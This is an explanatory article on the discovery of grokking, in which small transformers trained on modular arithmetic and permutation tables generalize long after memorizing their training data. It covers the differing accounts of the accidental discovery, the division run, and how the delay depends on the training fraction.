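# The Discovery of Grokking on Small Algorithmic Datasets

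## The task, the network and what was expected of it

Grokking occurs when a neural network fits its training data, does no better than chance on new examples for a long time, and then learns to generalize. A team at OpenAI came across it in 2021 while training very small networks on examples of arithmetic and similar operations. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that such a network could get every training example right, keep failing on nearly all the others for up to a thousand times as long as it had taken to learn the first set, and then get those right too. They took the word from the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who used it for an understanding so complete that the observer merges with the thing observed.

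### Operation tables

An operation table lists every equation a ∘ b = c for a finite set of symbols, where ∘ is a rule that combines two symbols into a third. Here is one for five symbols, with 25 cells, five of them left blank. The row gives the first symbol and the column gives the second.

| ∘ | V | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **V** | Y | V | Z | X | ? |
| **W** | V | W | X | Y | Z |
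| **X** | ? | X | V | ? | Y |
| **Y** | X | Y | W | Z | ? |
| **Z** | W | Z | ? | V | X |

Each symbol occurs once in each row and column, so a reader can work out that V ∘ Z is W without knowing what the letters stand for. Row X is missing both W and Z, but column V already contains a W, so X ∘ V must be Z. The table shows addition modulo 5, with V for 3, W for 0, X for 4, Y for 1 and Z for 2. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku. Their networks had to solve the same kind of puzzle with thousands of entries, often with half or more missing.

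Modular addition is addition on a clock face. For example, five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, 2023). The OpenAI team mostly used a clock with 97 positions, numbered 0 to 96. On that clock, 60 + 50 makes 110, which is 13 more than a full turn, so 60 + 50 = 13 (mod 97). Each ordered pair of numbers gives one equation, for a total of 97 × 97 = 9,409.

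Division on the same clock is stranger because there are no fractions. The answer to 5/3 (mod 97) is the whole number that gives 5 when multiplied by 3. It can be found by adding 97 to 5 until the result is divisible by 3. The first such result is 102, and 102 divided by 3 is 34, so 5/3 = 34 (mod 97). Since 97 is prime, there is always exactly one answer from 0 to 96 unless the divisor is 0. Leaving out division by 0 gives 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations. Neighbouring questions have answers that look unrelated. For example, 6/3 is 2, but 7/3 is 67.

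The other recurring table uses the elements of S5 instead of numbers. S5 is the group of all 120 ways of rearranging five objects, combined by performing one rearrangement after another. For example, one rearrangement swaps the objects in the first two places, and another swaps those in the second and third. Starting from ABCDE, the first swap gives BACDE and the second then gives BCADE. Doing them in the opposite order gives CABDE, so order matters in S5, as it does in division but not in addition. With 120 choices for each operand, the table has 14,400 equations.

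A random guess is right about 1% of the time on the two modular tables (one in 97) and about 0.8% of the time on S5 (one in 120). Each possible answer occurs equally often in all three tables, so favouring one answer doesn't help. With half the addition table showing, a guesser who ruled out the answers already present in the same row and column would have about 25 candidates left and would score around 4%, so a network stuck at 1% has not learned even to do this.

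### What goes into the network

The network receives each equation as five tokens (the units in which a language model handles text): the first element, the operation sign, the second element, the equals sign and the answer. Each element is a single arbitrary token, with no decimal digits or permutation notation. The token for 34 therefore doesn't indicate that 34 is next to 35, and the token for an element of S5 doesn't show which objects move where. To the network, 5/3 = 34 is as opaque as V ∘ Z = W in the table above is to a reader seeing it for the first time. It can learn about the elements only from the equations in which they occur.

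This choice of encoding also affects whether test accuracy lags behind training accuracy, so the delay is not inherent to modular addition. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained a simple network without attention on addition modulo 113. They first gave each number the usual "one-hot" code, a list of 113 digits that are all 0 except for a single 1, and then replaced these codes with random strings of 14 binary digits. The short strings carry no arithmetic information either, but with them training and test accuracy rose together. The researchers think this is because compact codes make the examples harder to memorize.

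The OpenAI network was a decoder-only transformer, a small version of the design behind today's large language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes information between positions through units called attention heads. In a decoder-only transformer, each position can use information only from itself and the positions before it. This network had 2 layers, 4 attention heads in each layer and a width of 128, meaning that it represented each token with 128 numbers. It had about 400,000 adjustable weights, not counting the embeddings, which are the lookup lists that turn tokens into numbers. That is small for a transformer, but it is more than 40 weights for every equation in the addition table. To check that the network had spare capacity, Power and colleagues scrambled the answers to up to 3,000 training equations, and the network still fitted all of them.

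For each run, they randomly chose a share of the equations, called the training fraction, as the training set and held back the rest as the validation set. Validation accuracy is the share of held-out equations that the network answers correctly. A held-out equation contains no new symbols, only a pairing that the network has not seen. In a table like addition, 60 + 50 may land in the training set and 50 + 60 in the validation set, so a network that had learned only that order is irrelevant could answer many held-out equations. Division and S5 are cleaner tests because order matters in both.

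Each optimization step updates the network's weights once, using a small batch of examples, here at most 512 equations. With half of the division table as training data (4,656 equations), an epoch, or one pass through the training set, takes about nine steps. Training to the team's usual limit of 100,000 steps therefore took the network through the same equations about 11,000 times.

### Why training can continue at 100% accuracy

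The team evaluated the network only on the answer token. At that position, the network produces a score for every symbol, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Accuracy is the share of equations for which the right symbol has the highest probability, regardless of the margin.

Training lowers the loss rather than optimizing accuracy directly. The loss in these experiments is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. Each step moves the weights against the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the gradient with respect to each score as the predicted probability minus the target probability, where the target is 1 for the correct symbol.

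| Probability of the correct answer | Loss | Gradient on its score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/97 (blind guess) | 4.575 | −0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | −0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | −0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | −0.001 |

A network that gives every correct training answer a probability of 0.9 has a training accuracy of 100%, but its loss is still about 0.105. The gradient on the correct score is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the next step raises that score slightly and lowers the 96 others. In exact arithmetic this never ends, because the loss reaches zero only at infinite scores, but on a real computer rounding can end it. Barron and colleagues calculate that with ordinary 32-bit numbers the standard software rounds the correct answer's gradient to exactly zero once that answer's probability is within about 6 parts in 100 million of 1.

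The loss can fall at this stage without the network learning anything. Suppose the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the 96 wrong symbols. Doubling all of its scores leaves every prediction the same, but raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.9999 and cuts the loss from 0.105 to about 0.0001. Prieto and colleagues found that such scaling dominated the updates once their networks had reached 100% training accuracy.

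Loss and accuracy can also diverge on held-out data, because a network's mistakes add more to the loss as it grows more confident. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18, while its validation error, the share of wrong answers, fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. They advised against using validation loss to decide when to stop training.

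### Overfitting, early stopping and double descent

A network overfits when it does well on its training data and poorly on new data. Memorization here means the extreme case, in which the network fits the training equations but does no better than chance on the held-out ones. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020) describe the usual course of overfitting in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* At first the training and test losses both fall, the training loss faster. Then the test loss rises while the training loss keeps falling, eventually close to zero.

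The obvious remedy is early stopping, in which the experimenter watches performance on held-out data during training and keeps the network from the point where it was best. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* describes this as the prevailing wisdom when the OpenAI team began its work, with researchers typically ending a run once the test loss started to rise. Ishida and colleagues addressed the same worry differently. They set a minimum for the training loss and reversed the direction of the updates whenever the loss fell below it, which improved test performance on their benchmarks.

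Opinion varied, though. Soudry and colleagues had given a mathematical reason to keep training after the training error reaches zero. They proved that for linear classifiers trained by plain gradient descent, the boundary between the classes keeps moving towards the one that leaves the widest margin around the training examples. It moves extremely slowly, and the remaining distance shrinks roughly as one over the logarithm of the number of steps. The proof does not cover a whole transformer or the Adam family of optimizers that the OpenAI team used, but it fits the small late gains that people saw in practice.

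The best-known exception to the usual account of overfitting is double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) showed that this can happen as networks get larger and, more relevantly here, as a single network trains for longer. They trained image classifiers on photographs, 20% of which they had deliberately mislabelled. In large networks, test error rose around the point where the network could only just fit the training set, then fell with further training. Medium-sized networks followed the classical U-shaped curve and did better with early stopping.

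Their intuition, worked out for network size, is that at the peak there is effectively only one way to fit the data, and forcing it to match wrong labels ruins the rest of the fit. A larger network can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find a good one. They think longer training has a similar effect because it raises the number of examples a network can fit. The peak was most pronounced with wrong labels and often flattened into a plateau without them.

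Anyone who knew the work on double descent in 2021 had reason to think that longer training could sometimes undo overfitting. But the operation tables are a poor match for that work. Their labels are all correct, and Power and colleagues saw validation accuracy stay flat and then rise, rather than fall and recover. Validation loss did fall a second time, but in some runs this happened tens of thousands of epochs after the training loss had become very small, whereas the peak in double descent occurs near the point where the network first fits its data. Power and colleagues thought the two phenomena might be distinct.

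The evidence for training longer also suggested only small gains. Soudry and colleagues followed a classifier that was already right on about 90% of validation images before its late improvement, which added only 0.2 percentage points. By any of these standards, a network with perfect training accuracy and 1% validation accuracy was a failed run.

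## The first observation

At OpenAI, networks learning mathematics would often score 100% on the training data and fail every test on new examples. Alethea Power, the first author of the 2022 paper, described this in a talk in San Francisco on 14 September 2022, transcribed in Girl Geek X's *OpenAI Lightning Talks (Video + Transcript)* (2022). Power compared the networks to a child who knows that the response to "six plus four" is "10" but has no idea how to add. There seemed to be no point in training such a network further, but the team found by accident that more training could help.

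### Two accounts of the accident

Power told the audience that a coworker went on vacation and forgot to stop one of these experiments. When he came back a week later, the network had learned the task. Quanta Magazine retold the story in April 2024, quoting Power's talk, and added that automatic testing alerted the rest of the team to the unexpected accuracy. Neither version names the coworker.

MIT Technology Review had published a different account in March 2024, in *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*. According to the article, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to find out how many sums a language model needed to be trained on before it could add any two numbers. At first their models memorized the sums and failed on new ones. Burda and Edwards then accidentally left some of the experiments running for days instead of hours, and when they came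 back, the models could add. They teamed up with colleagues to study what had happened.

Power's account in Quanta involves one coworker and one forgotten run, while MIT Technology Review describes two researchers and several runs. In Quanta, automatic tests revealed the result, whereas in MIT Technology Review the two researchers found it when they returned. The accounts may still describe the same event, since Burda or Edwards could be the coworker who went on vacation, and a week away is consistent with training for days rather than hours.

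Power is the better witness, having worked on the project, but was describing somebody else's run about a year and a half or more after it happened. Power also told the story for its moral, in a talk titled "If At First You Don't Succeed, Try Try Again", to encourage people to apply for jobs at OpenAI. MIT Technology Review doesn't quote Burda or Edwards on the accident or give another source for it. It also dates their experiments to "two years ago", meaning early 2022, but the team had already presented its results in May 2021. A later article, Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, repeats that the researchers left a model training by accident but adds no names or details. Stephen Welch wanted to ask the team about the story for the Welch Labs video *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025), but could not reach them.

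Power and colleagues don't mention an accident in their paper. None of the accounts gives the training fraction, the optimizer or the number of steps for the forgotten run. At ten steps a second, a week of training would come to about six million steps, but the actual speed is unknown. Both magazines describe the task as addition, whereas the run shown in the paper was on division, with a step limit chosen for the purpose. The published curve therefore almost certainly comes from a later, deliberate run. The accident explains why anyone trained one of these networks for so long, but the evidence for grokking doesn't depend on which account of the accident is right.

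### Publication and name

The team first presented the work at the Math-AI workshop, held on Friday 7 May 2021 according to the workshop's *Schedule* (2021). The one-day online workshop covered mathematical reasoning and was attached to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. The workshop's *Call for Papers* (2021) set deadlines of 26 February for submissions and 12 April for final versions. Unless the team changed the subject of its paper after submitting it, the discovery happened before the end of February 2021.

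Grokking was first presented as a poster at ICLR's Math-AI workshop, *The Role of Mathematical Reasoning in General Artificial Intelligence*. The workshop's three contributed talks were all on other papers. Its *Accepted Papers* page lists Edwards first among the five authors, which fits MIT Technology Review's account, though author order is weak evidence about who left a computer running. The workshop did not count as formal publication, so authors could still publish their papers elsewhere. On 6 January 2022 the team posted the paper on arXiv, a public repository for research papers, with Power's name first. Some writers therefore date grokking to 2021, the year of the workshop, and others to 2022.

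The name comes from Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, in which "grok" is a Martian word. Power explained the choice in the talk. When the team looked inside a network that had learned addition modulo 97, they found the numbers arranged in a circle, like the hours on a clock. In Power's words, the network "became the knowledge it was trying to get". The accuracy curve alone could not support this claim, which is about the network's weights.

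In the paper, Power and colleagues used "grokking" for a pattern visible on a graph, in which validation accuracy starts to climb from chance towards 100% long after severe overfitting. Arvind Neelakantan and colleagues had published what the team called a "grok-like" learning curve in 2015, but the team attributed it to difficulty in optimizing the network. A late jump in accuracy counts as grokking only if the network had already fitted its training data and was failing on everything else.

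### The division run

The paper's best-known graph shows a network learning division modulo 97 from half of the equations, with the other 4,656 held back. The table below combines the accuracy curves with the loss curves, which Power and colleagues put in an appendix. All step counts are rounded.

| Optimization step | Epoch | What happened | Place on an evenly spaced axis one metre long |
|---|---|---|---|
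| 100 | 11 | Validation loss began to rise | 0.1 mm |
| Under 1,000 | Under 110 | Training accuracy came close to 100% | Under 1 mm |
| About 100,000 | 11,000 | Validation accuracy began to leave chance, and validation loss began to fall | 10 cm |
| Close to 1,000,000 | 110,000 | Validation accuracy came close to 100% | Almost 1 m |

The epoch figures are based on the team's usual batch size of 512 equations, which they don't restate for this run. At that size an epoch takes about nine steps, so a million steps make about 110,000 passes through the training set. If the software ended each pass with a small batch of the 48 leftover equations, a pass took ten steps and the total was 100,000. Either way, the network had trained on every equation in the training set at least 10,000 times before it showed much sign that it could answer any others.

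Power and colleagues describe the delay in two ways that don't quite match. In the main text, they say validation accuracy starts to rise only after 1,000 times as many steps as training accuracy needed to get close to its best. In the caption, they say training accuracy is close to perfect before step 1,000 and there is very little generalization until step 100,000, which means the delay is at least a factor of 100. Both descriptions can be right if the network had nearly fitted its training data by about step 100. Otherwise, the factor of 1,000 describes when the network finished generalizing, not when it started.

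The graph's horizontal axis is logarithmic, so every tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width. The stretch from 100 to 1,000 is as wide as the stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000, although the second covers a thousand times as many steps. This keeps the early rise in training accuracy visible, which on an ordinary axis a metre long would fit into the first millimetre. But it also compresses the late rise in validation accuracy into what looks like a fairly steep climb at the right-hand edge. On the metre-long axis, validation accuracy would stay flat for the first 10 centimetres and climb over the other 90.

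In this run, validation accuracy climbed over about 900,000 steps, about nine times as long as all the training before the climb. It gained an average of one percentage point for every 1,000 passes through the training set. Power spoke of an "aha" moment, and MIT Technology Review wrote that it was as if a lightbulb had switched on, but this improvement was remarkable for how late it came, not for its speed. Other runs may well have risen faster.

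### What the loss was doing in the meantime

Validation accuracy stayed near 1% for most of the first 100,000 steps, but the model was still changing. Its validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then began to fall.

The loss, unlike accuracy, depends on how wrong an answer is. It is about 0.9 if the network gives the correct symbol a probability of 40% and narrowly prefers another, but 13.8 if that probability is one in a million. The rising average loss therefore means the network was typically giving the correct held-out answers less and less probability. It was still changing and, judging by its outputs, seemed to be getting worse.

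An experimenter who followed the usual advice and kept the network with the lowest early validation loss would have chosen the one from about step 100, after 11 passes through the data. To the nearest power of ten, validation loss began to fall at the same step as validation accuracy began to rise, so during the long flat stretch the experimenter would have seen no clear sign in either curve that the network would ever generalize.

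The loss could rise and then fall whether or not the network was making hidden progress before step 100,000. It might have been gradually developing a method for division while its memorized answers masked the effect, or it might have been drifting until it reached one by chance. Telling these apart would require examining the weights during training, because the two curves measure only the network's answers.

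### A run chosen for its long delay

The team's main text calls the division run "a typical example" of late generalization, while the caption calls it "a dramatic example". "Dramatic" fits better, because the run's settings were unusual. For most experiments the team used AdamW, an optimizer that combines Adam, which adjusts the size of the updates separately for each weight, with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Weight decay greatly reduces the number of examples a network needs to generalize on the team's tables, but for the division run they left it out and used plain Adam. They also raised the limit from the usual 100,000 steps to a million. They wrote that they did this to emphasize how late generalization can begin.

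That explanation is in the appendix. The workshop limited the main text to four pages, warned that reviewers might not read further, and recommended putting minor details such as training settings in the supplementary material. As a result, the main text omits two important settings. The team had turned off weight decay and multiplied its usual step limit by ten. With the usual limit, this run would have ended at about the point where validation accuracy began to change, and the team would have recorded a failure to generalize.

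Power and colleagues saw late generalization with every operation their networks could learn, but they found it typical only when the training set was close to the smallest one from which the network could generalize within the step limit. The length of the delay in the division run is therefore a poor guide to the delay with a different table, training set or optimizer. They repeated their experiments with three random seeds, or starting points, but don't report how much the delay in the division run varied between them.

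The result is still real, even though the team went looking for an extreme example. Just as one well-described patient in a medical case report can show that something is possible, the division run is enough to show that a network at chance long after fitting its training data doesn't always stay there.

The network got nearly all of the 4,656 held-out equations right, and blind guessing would get only about 48, so luck can't explain the result. A programming error is a more serious concern. The most obvious one would be held-out equations slipping into the training set, but then the network should have learned them with the rest in the first 1,000 steps, not 100,000 steps later. Power also said in the talk that the team wrote two completely independent implementations and saw the same behaviour in both on a wide variety of tasks. This makes a simple bug much less likely, although the paper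 doesn't describe the second implementation, so the only evidence for it is the team's own account.

A single run can't show what caused the delay. The lack of weight decay, the half-empty table, the choice of division and the design of the network all stayed the same throughout, and any of them might have mattered. Near-perfect accuracy also doesn't identify the method the network learned, since any correct way of dividing modulo 97 gives the same answers. In the team's other runs, training and validation accuracy tended to rise much more closely together when the training set was larger, which was a strong clue about the delay.

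## Controlled experiments on the training fraction

Power and colleagues followed up on this clue by varying the training fraction and keeping the other settings fixed. They used S5, with its 14,400 equations, and measured the time to generalization, the number of optimization steps until validation accuracy first reached 99%. They took the median over seven random seeds and raised the usual limit of 100,000 steps to 500,000 so that slower runs could finish.

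When the training set covered about 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data (144 equations) lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. But having less data didn't slow the fitting of the training set, which still took between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and generally got a little faster as the set shrank.

These increases compound. Going from 30% of the table to 25% removes 720 of the 4,320 training equations, or one in six. If the rate holds over the whole interval, the time grows by a factor of 1.4⁵ to 1.5⁵, or about 5 to 8. A network that needed 20,000 steps at 30% would need between 108,000 and 152,000 at 25%, so it would have counted as a failure under the team's usual limit. At 20% it would need between about 580,000 and 1.2 million, more than even the longer limit allowed.

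In most machine learning, a smaller training set leads to a worse final result, and further training doesn't make up for the missing data. On S5, the networks still reached 100% validation accuracy over a range of training fractions, but they took longer with less data. Power and colleagues describe this as a way to trade computing for data, though near 25%, using a sixth less data requires 5 to 8 times as much training. They saw a similar pattern on every table that their networks could learn, but they give the 40–50% figure only for S5.

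The comparison is fairly well controlled. Under the team's rule for batch sizes, the batch stays at 512 equations throughout this range, and the validation set grows only from 10,080 equations to 10,800. However, a pass through 4,320 equations takes 8.4 steps and a pass through 3,600 takes 7.0, so at 25% the network trains on each equation 20% more often in the same number of steps. The slowdown is therefore larger when counted in epochs, a factor of about 6.5 to 9, and the extra repetition doesn't make up for the missing equations.

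### Runs that hit the limit

Some runs may not reach 99% before the limit, and then the experimenter knows only that they would have needed longer. With seven seeds, the median is the fourth-fastest time, so up to three runs can fail to finish without affecting it, provided that the experimenter counts them as slow and doesn't drop them. Power and colleagues don't explain how they treated unfinished runs.

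Mean delays are less reliable because one slow run can change them greatly. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a small network without attention on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. Four of their five seeds reached 99% test accuracy, after 22,000, 28,000, 34,000 and 212,000 steps. The fifth had not reached it when they stopped training at 400,000 steps. They report a mean delay of 72,000 steps, which leaves out the fifth run. If that run had succeeded at the limit, the mean would have been about 137,000. The median delay is 32,000 steps however long the fifth run would have taken. All five runs used the same training equations, so the spread comes from the random starting weights alone.

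As with the division run, stopping training too early can make slow generalization look like failure. In one experiment in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), no network generalized within 20,000 steps, and the team at first concluded that their intervention had prevented it. With 30,000 steps, most networks generalized.

### Exponential growth or a minimum training fraction?

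Power and colleagues call the increase in training time exponential, meaning that removing each percentage point of training data multiplies the time by about the same factor. The time may instead grow without limit as the training fraction approaches some minimum. The two patterns are hard to tell apart over a narrow range of training fractions. The table below compares two invented curves that agree at 30% and 25%. The first multiplies the time by 1.48 for each lost point. In the second, the time is proportional to 1/(*r* − 22)², where *r* is the training fraction in percent, so networks trained on 22% or less never generalize.

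| Training fraction | Time if growth is exponential (30% = 1) | Time if it diverges at 22% (30% = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 1 |
| 27% | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 25% | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 24% | 10.5 | 16 |
| 23% | 16 | 64 |
| 22% | 23 | never |

Between 25% and 30%, the curves differ by at most about a quarter, a difference that could easily be missed with seven seeds if the times vary as much as Manir and Rupa's did. Below 25%, the curves separate quickly, but runs also start to reach the limit.

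The exponential curve can't hold for every training fraction. At zero it still gives a finite time to generalize, but no network can fill in a table without seeing any of its entries. There must be some minimum fraction, though it is less clear whether networks slow down at 25–30% because they are close to it.

### A toy model with a minimum training size

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) gave a reason to expect both a minimum training fraction and a slowdown just above it. They studied a toy network that represents each number by an embedding, adds the embeddings of the two operands and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. They trained it on ordinary addition, without wrap-around. They treated 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as the same example, so the numbers 0 to 9 gave 55 examples.

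Suppose this network has learned that 6 + 8 = 14, and 5 + 9 was not in the training set. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same point as those of 6 and 8, the decoder gets the same input for both sums and outputs 14 for 5 + 9 too. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram. In this model, the network generalizes by arranging its embeddings this way.

The training data can force the embeddings into a particular arrangement. Liu and colleagues assume an ideal network that fits every training example and whose decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs. If two training examples have the same answer, the embeddings in each must then add up to the same point. Each such pair of examples gives an equation that the embeddings must satisfy. With enough equations, the only possible arrangement is a straight line with the numbers in order and equally spaced.

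Liu and colleagues work through a case with the numbers 0 to 5, which give 21 possible examples. The training set contains 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 4, 1 + 3, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 3 + 3. The equations can't determine where the line starts or how wide the gaps are, so put 0 at position 0 and 1 at position 1. The other positions follow:

- 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 have the same answer, so 2 is at position 2.
- 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 have the same answer, so 4 is one place beyond 3.
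- 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 have the same answer. With 4 one place beyond 3, this works only if 3 is at position 3 and 4 is at position 4.
- 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 have the same answer, so 5 is at position 5.

Seven examples are therefore enough to place all six numbers. (Liu and colleagues say eight, but they count 2 + 4 twice.) The network still couldn't answer every problem. It would place 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 at the same point, but without a training example whose answer is 3, the decoder couldn't learn what to output there.

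For the numbers 0 to 9, the team calculated the probability that a random training set determines the whole line. This probability rises sharply at a training fraction of about 40%, or 22 of the 55 examples. They then trained real networks and recorded how many steps it took to form more than 95% of the possible parallelograms. The number of steps also changed abruptly at about 40%. Below that fraction, runs tended not to pass 95% within the limit of 10,000 steps.

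The model predicts the training time as well. Liu and colleagues replaced the real loss with a simpler one, which adds up the squared distances between points that ought to coincide and divides by the overall size of the embeddings. Training on this loss works rather like a set of springs pulling the numbers into line. Any departure from the line is a mixture of patterns, each of which shrinks exponentially at its own rate, so the slowest one determines how long the whole process takes:

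steps ≈ 1 / (λ₃ × η)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and λ₃ is the rate at which the slowest pattern shrinks. (λ₁ and λ₂ are always zero, because nothing determines the line's position or scale.) After this many steps the slowest pattern has shrunk by a factor of about 2.7, and the team's networks took about three times as long to settle into a line. With too little data, λ₃ is also zero, so a number can sit off the line with nothing to pull it back, and more training doesn't help. Above the minimum amount of data, λ₃ tends to grow as data is added, and doubling λ₃ halves the time.

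In the team's trained networks, the time fell with more data, as the model predicts, but the step counts didn't match the predictions closely. The experimental threshold depends on a limit of 10,000 steps, so by itself it has the same weakness as the S5 measurement. The calculated threshold is better evidence for a true minimum because it comes from counting equations and doesn't depend on a time limit.

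However, this minimum is for a toy network with addition built in, while a transformer has to learn how to combine its inputs. The 40% figure is also specific to a table of ten numbers. With 97 numbers, ordinary addition has 4,753 examples and 193 possible answers. A random 10% of the examples would supply at least 282 equations, about three times the 95 needed to fix the line if they are all independent. By this count, the minimum for large tables should be well below 10%, yet networks learning addition modulo 97 often fail with more data than that. A real network may not learn the structure even when it has enough data to determine it.

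Another limitation Liu and colleagues list is that their networks mostly had one-dimensional embeddings. A network with many dimensions could line up the numbers along one of them, ignore the rest and generalize with hardly any exact parallelograms. They also tried S3, the group of six rearrangements of three objects, using a network with matrix multiplication built in, and found a threshold of about 50%. Because order matters in S3, deducing a new parallelogram takes three known ones, rather than two as in addition. The networks did at least as well as their parallelograms predicted, which suggests that they also had some other way of generalizing.

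The team tested the idea on a transformer trained on addition modulo 53. After 1,000 steps it got every training example right but only about 10% of the validation examples, and a two-dimensional projection of its embeddings showed no pattern. After 20,000 steps it got everything right, and the numbers formed a circle in the projection. This supports a link between structure and generalization, though the team points out that a projection can miss existing structure. They also found that the time to generalization rose rapidly below a certain training-set size on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They had to cut the training set to 1,000 images and enlarge the starting weights to get grokking on MNIST.

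### Later measurements

Two studies from 2024 measured how learning modular addition depends on the amount of training data. Hu, Zhou and Yu (2024), in *Exploring Grokking*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97. With 15% of the addition table, the model had not generalized after 25,000 epochs. With 30%, it fitted the training data in about 200 steps, and its validation accuracy jumped at around step 6,000 and reached 100% at step 9,100. With 45%, there was only a small delay between fitting the training data and generalizing.

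The same researchers then ran OpenAI's published code on the same table and got different thresholds. Validation accuracy started to improve only when the training fraction reached about 40%. The delay was still obvious at 60% and almost disappeared at 75% and 90%. The minimum fraction in practice therefore depends on the network and training procedure as well as on the table.

In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), Zhu, Fu and colleagues trained another one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. With 1,000 or 1,500 training equations, the network didn't reach 50% test accuracy. With about 2,000, or 16% of the table, it reached 100% after roughly 3,500 steps, and with much more data it took only about 500 steps.

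In three of these setups, the boundary falls at a similar number of equations. Hu and colleagues' one-layer network failed with about 1,400, Zhu and colleagues' failed with 1,500 and succeeded with 2,000, and four of Manir and Rupa's five runs succeeded with 1,882. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the networks and step limits differed and OpenAI's code needed roughly twice as many equations.

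Other researchers have fitted formulas to the training time, and they don't agree on the shape of the curve. In *Predator-Prey Model*, Lopatin, Kozyrev and Pechen (2025) trained a small transformer on addition modulo 139, using random subsets of half the table. They measured the time to 95% test accuracy instead of 99%, because with little data the accuracy fluctuated too much near the top. The logarithm of this time rose almost linearly as they reduced the data, so the time itself grew exponentially, as Power and colleagues had reported. They picture a network that has fitted its training data as wandering at random along the flat floor of a ravine until it reaches a region where it generalizes, and they explain the exponential growth with a formula for chemical reaction rates.

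Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, fitted a power law instead. They trained a transformer the same size as OpenAI's on addition modulo 97 and S5, and found that the time followed *a* × *r*^(−γ) + *b*, where *r* is the training fraction and *a*, *b* and γ are fitted constants. They credit Žunkovič and Ilievski with predicting this form. The formula gives a finite time for any training fraction above zero, so it sets no higher minimum. They used it to decide when to give up on a run, but noted that no finite amount of training can prove that a network will never generalize.

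The largest survey, Kataria's *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), covers 384 combinations of settings for networks without attention. Kataria fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.04, so doubling the training fraction makes generalization about four times as fast. This effect is far weaker than the one Power and colleagues found on S5. Under Kataria's power law, reducing the training fraction from 30% to 25% would lengthen training by a factor of only 1.45, compared with 5 to 8 for Power and colleagues. A power law would need an exponent of about 9 to 11 to match the S5 result.

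The gap is probably due in part to the range of training fractions. Kataria tested only four, from 30% to 97%, so the fit mostly describes the region where generalization is already fairly fast. The fit also leaves out the 59 runs that had not generalized after 150,000 steps. If many of those had small training sets, dropping them would make the curve look flatter than it is. A second analysis that included them confirmed that more data speeds up generalization.

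None of these fits can show whether the time diverges, because a curve fitted to successful runs gives little information about the fractions at which runs fail. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) raises a related objection to claims that grokking is a phase transition, a sharp change of state like freezing. It argues that steep curves at a single table size aren't enough, and that researchers should repeat the measurement for several values of the modulus, as physicists do with systems of different sizes. A true threshold should appear consistently across sizes.

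The best evidence for a real minimum comes from networks that have already generalized. According to *When Data Falls Short* (2025), such a network can lose the ability if it is trained further on too small a dataset, an effect called "ungrokking". If too little data only delayed generalization, the network should have kept the ability. The usual explanation is that below a critical data size, memorizing the examples is more efficient than using the general rule, so training favours memorization. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) connects this critical size to a threshold measured in a network with only 12,000 weights. Above the minimum, the time needed to generalize could still follow an exponential over a wide range.

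### Why large training sets show almost no delay

The delay between memorization and generalization shrinks with more training data because the network generalizes sooner. Memorization takes about as long as before. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the network fitted its training set within about 500 steps whatever the set's size, while the time to generalization fell from 3,500 steps to about 500 as the set grew.

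At the rate Power and colleagues found on S5, the gap between fitting the training set and generalizing would close quickly as the training fraction increased. A network that needed 100,000 steps to generalize at a training fraction of 25% would need only about 1,700 to 3,500 at 35%, which is within the time it takes to fit the training set. The rate may well fall before the fraction reaches 35%, and they report it only for fractions around 25–30%.

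In the toy model, more data adds springs and increases λ₃, so the embeddings reach a linear arrangement sooner. If this happens while the decoder is still learning the training examples, validation accuracy rises along with training accuracy, without a long period of pure memorization. Liu and colleagues call this outcome "comprehension" and reserve "grokking" for runs in which validation accuracy reaches 90% at least 1,000 steps after training accuracy does. The 1,000-step cutoff is a convention, since the delay shrinks gradually as data is added.

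A nearly complete table is also easier to fill in. With 90% of the addition table modulo 97 given, guessing among the answers not already present in the same row or column would score about 64%, up from about 4% with half the table given. A network that had learned only this method would be far above chance, so accuracy is much less likely to stay at 1% for long when most of the table is in the training set.

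## Controlled experiments on weight decay and other training choices

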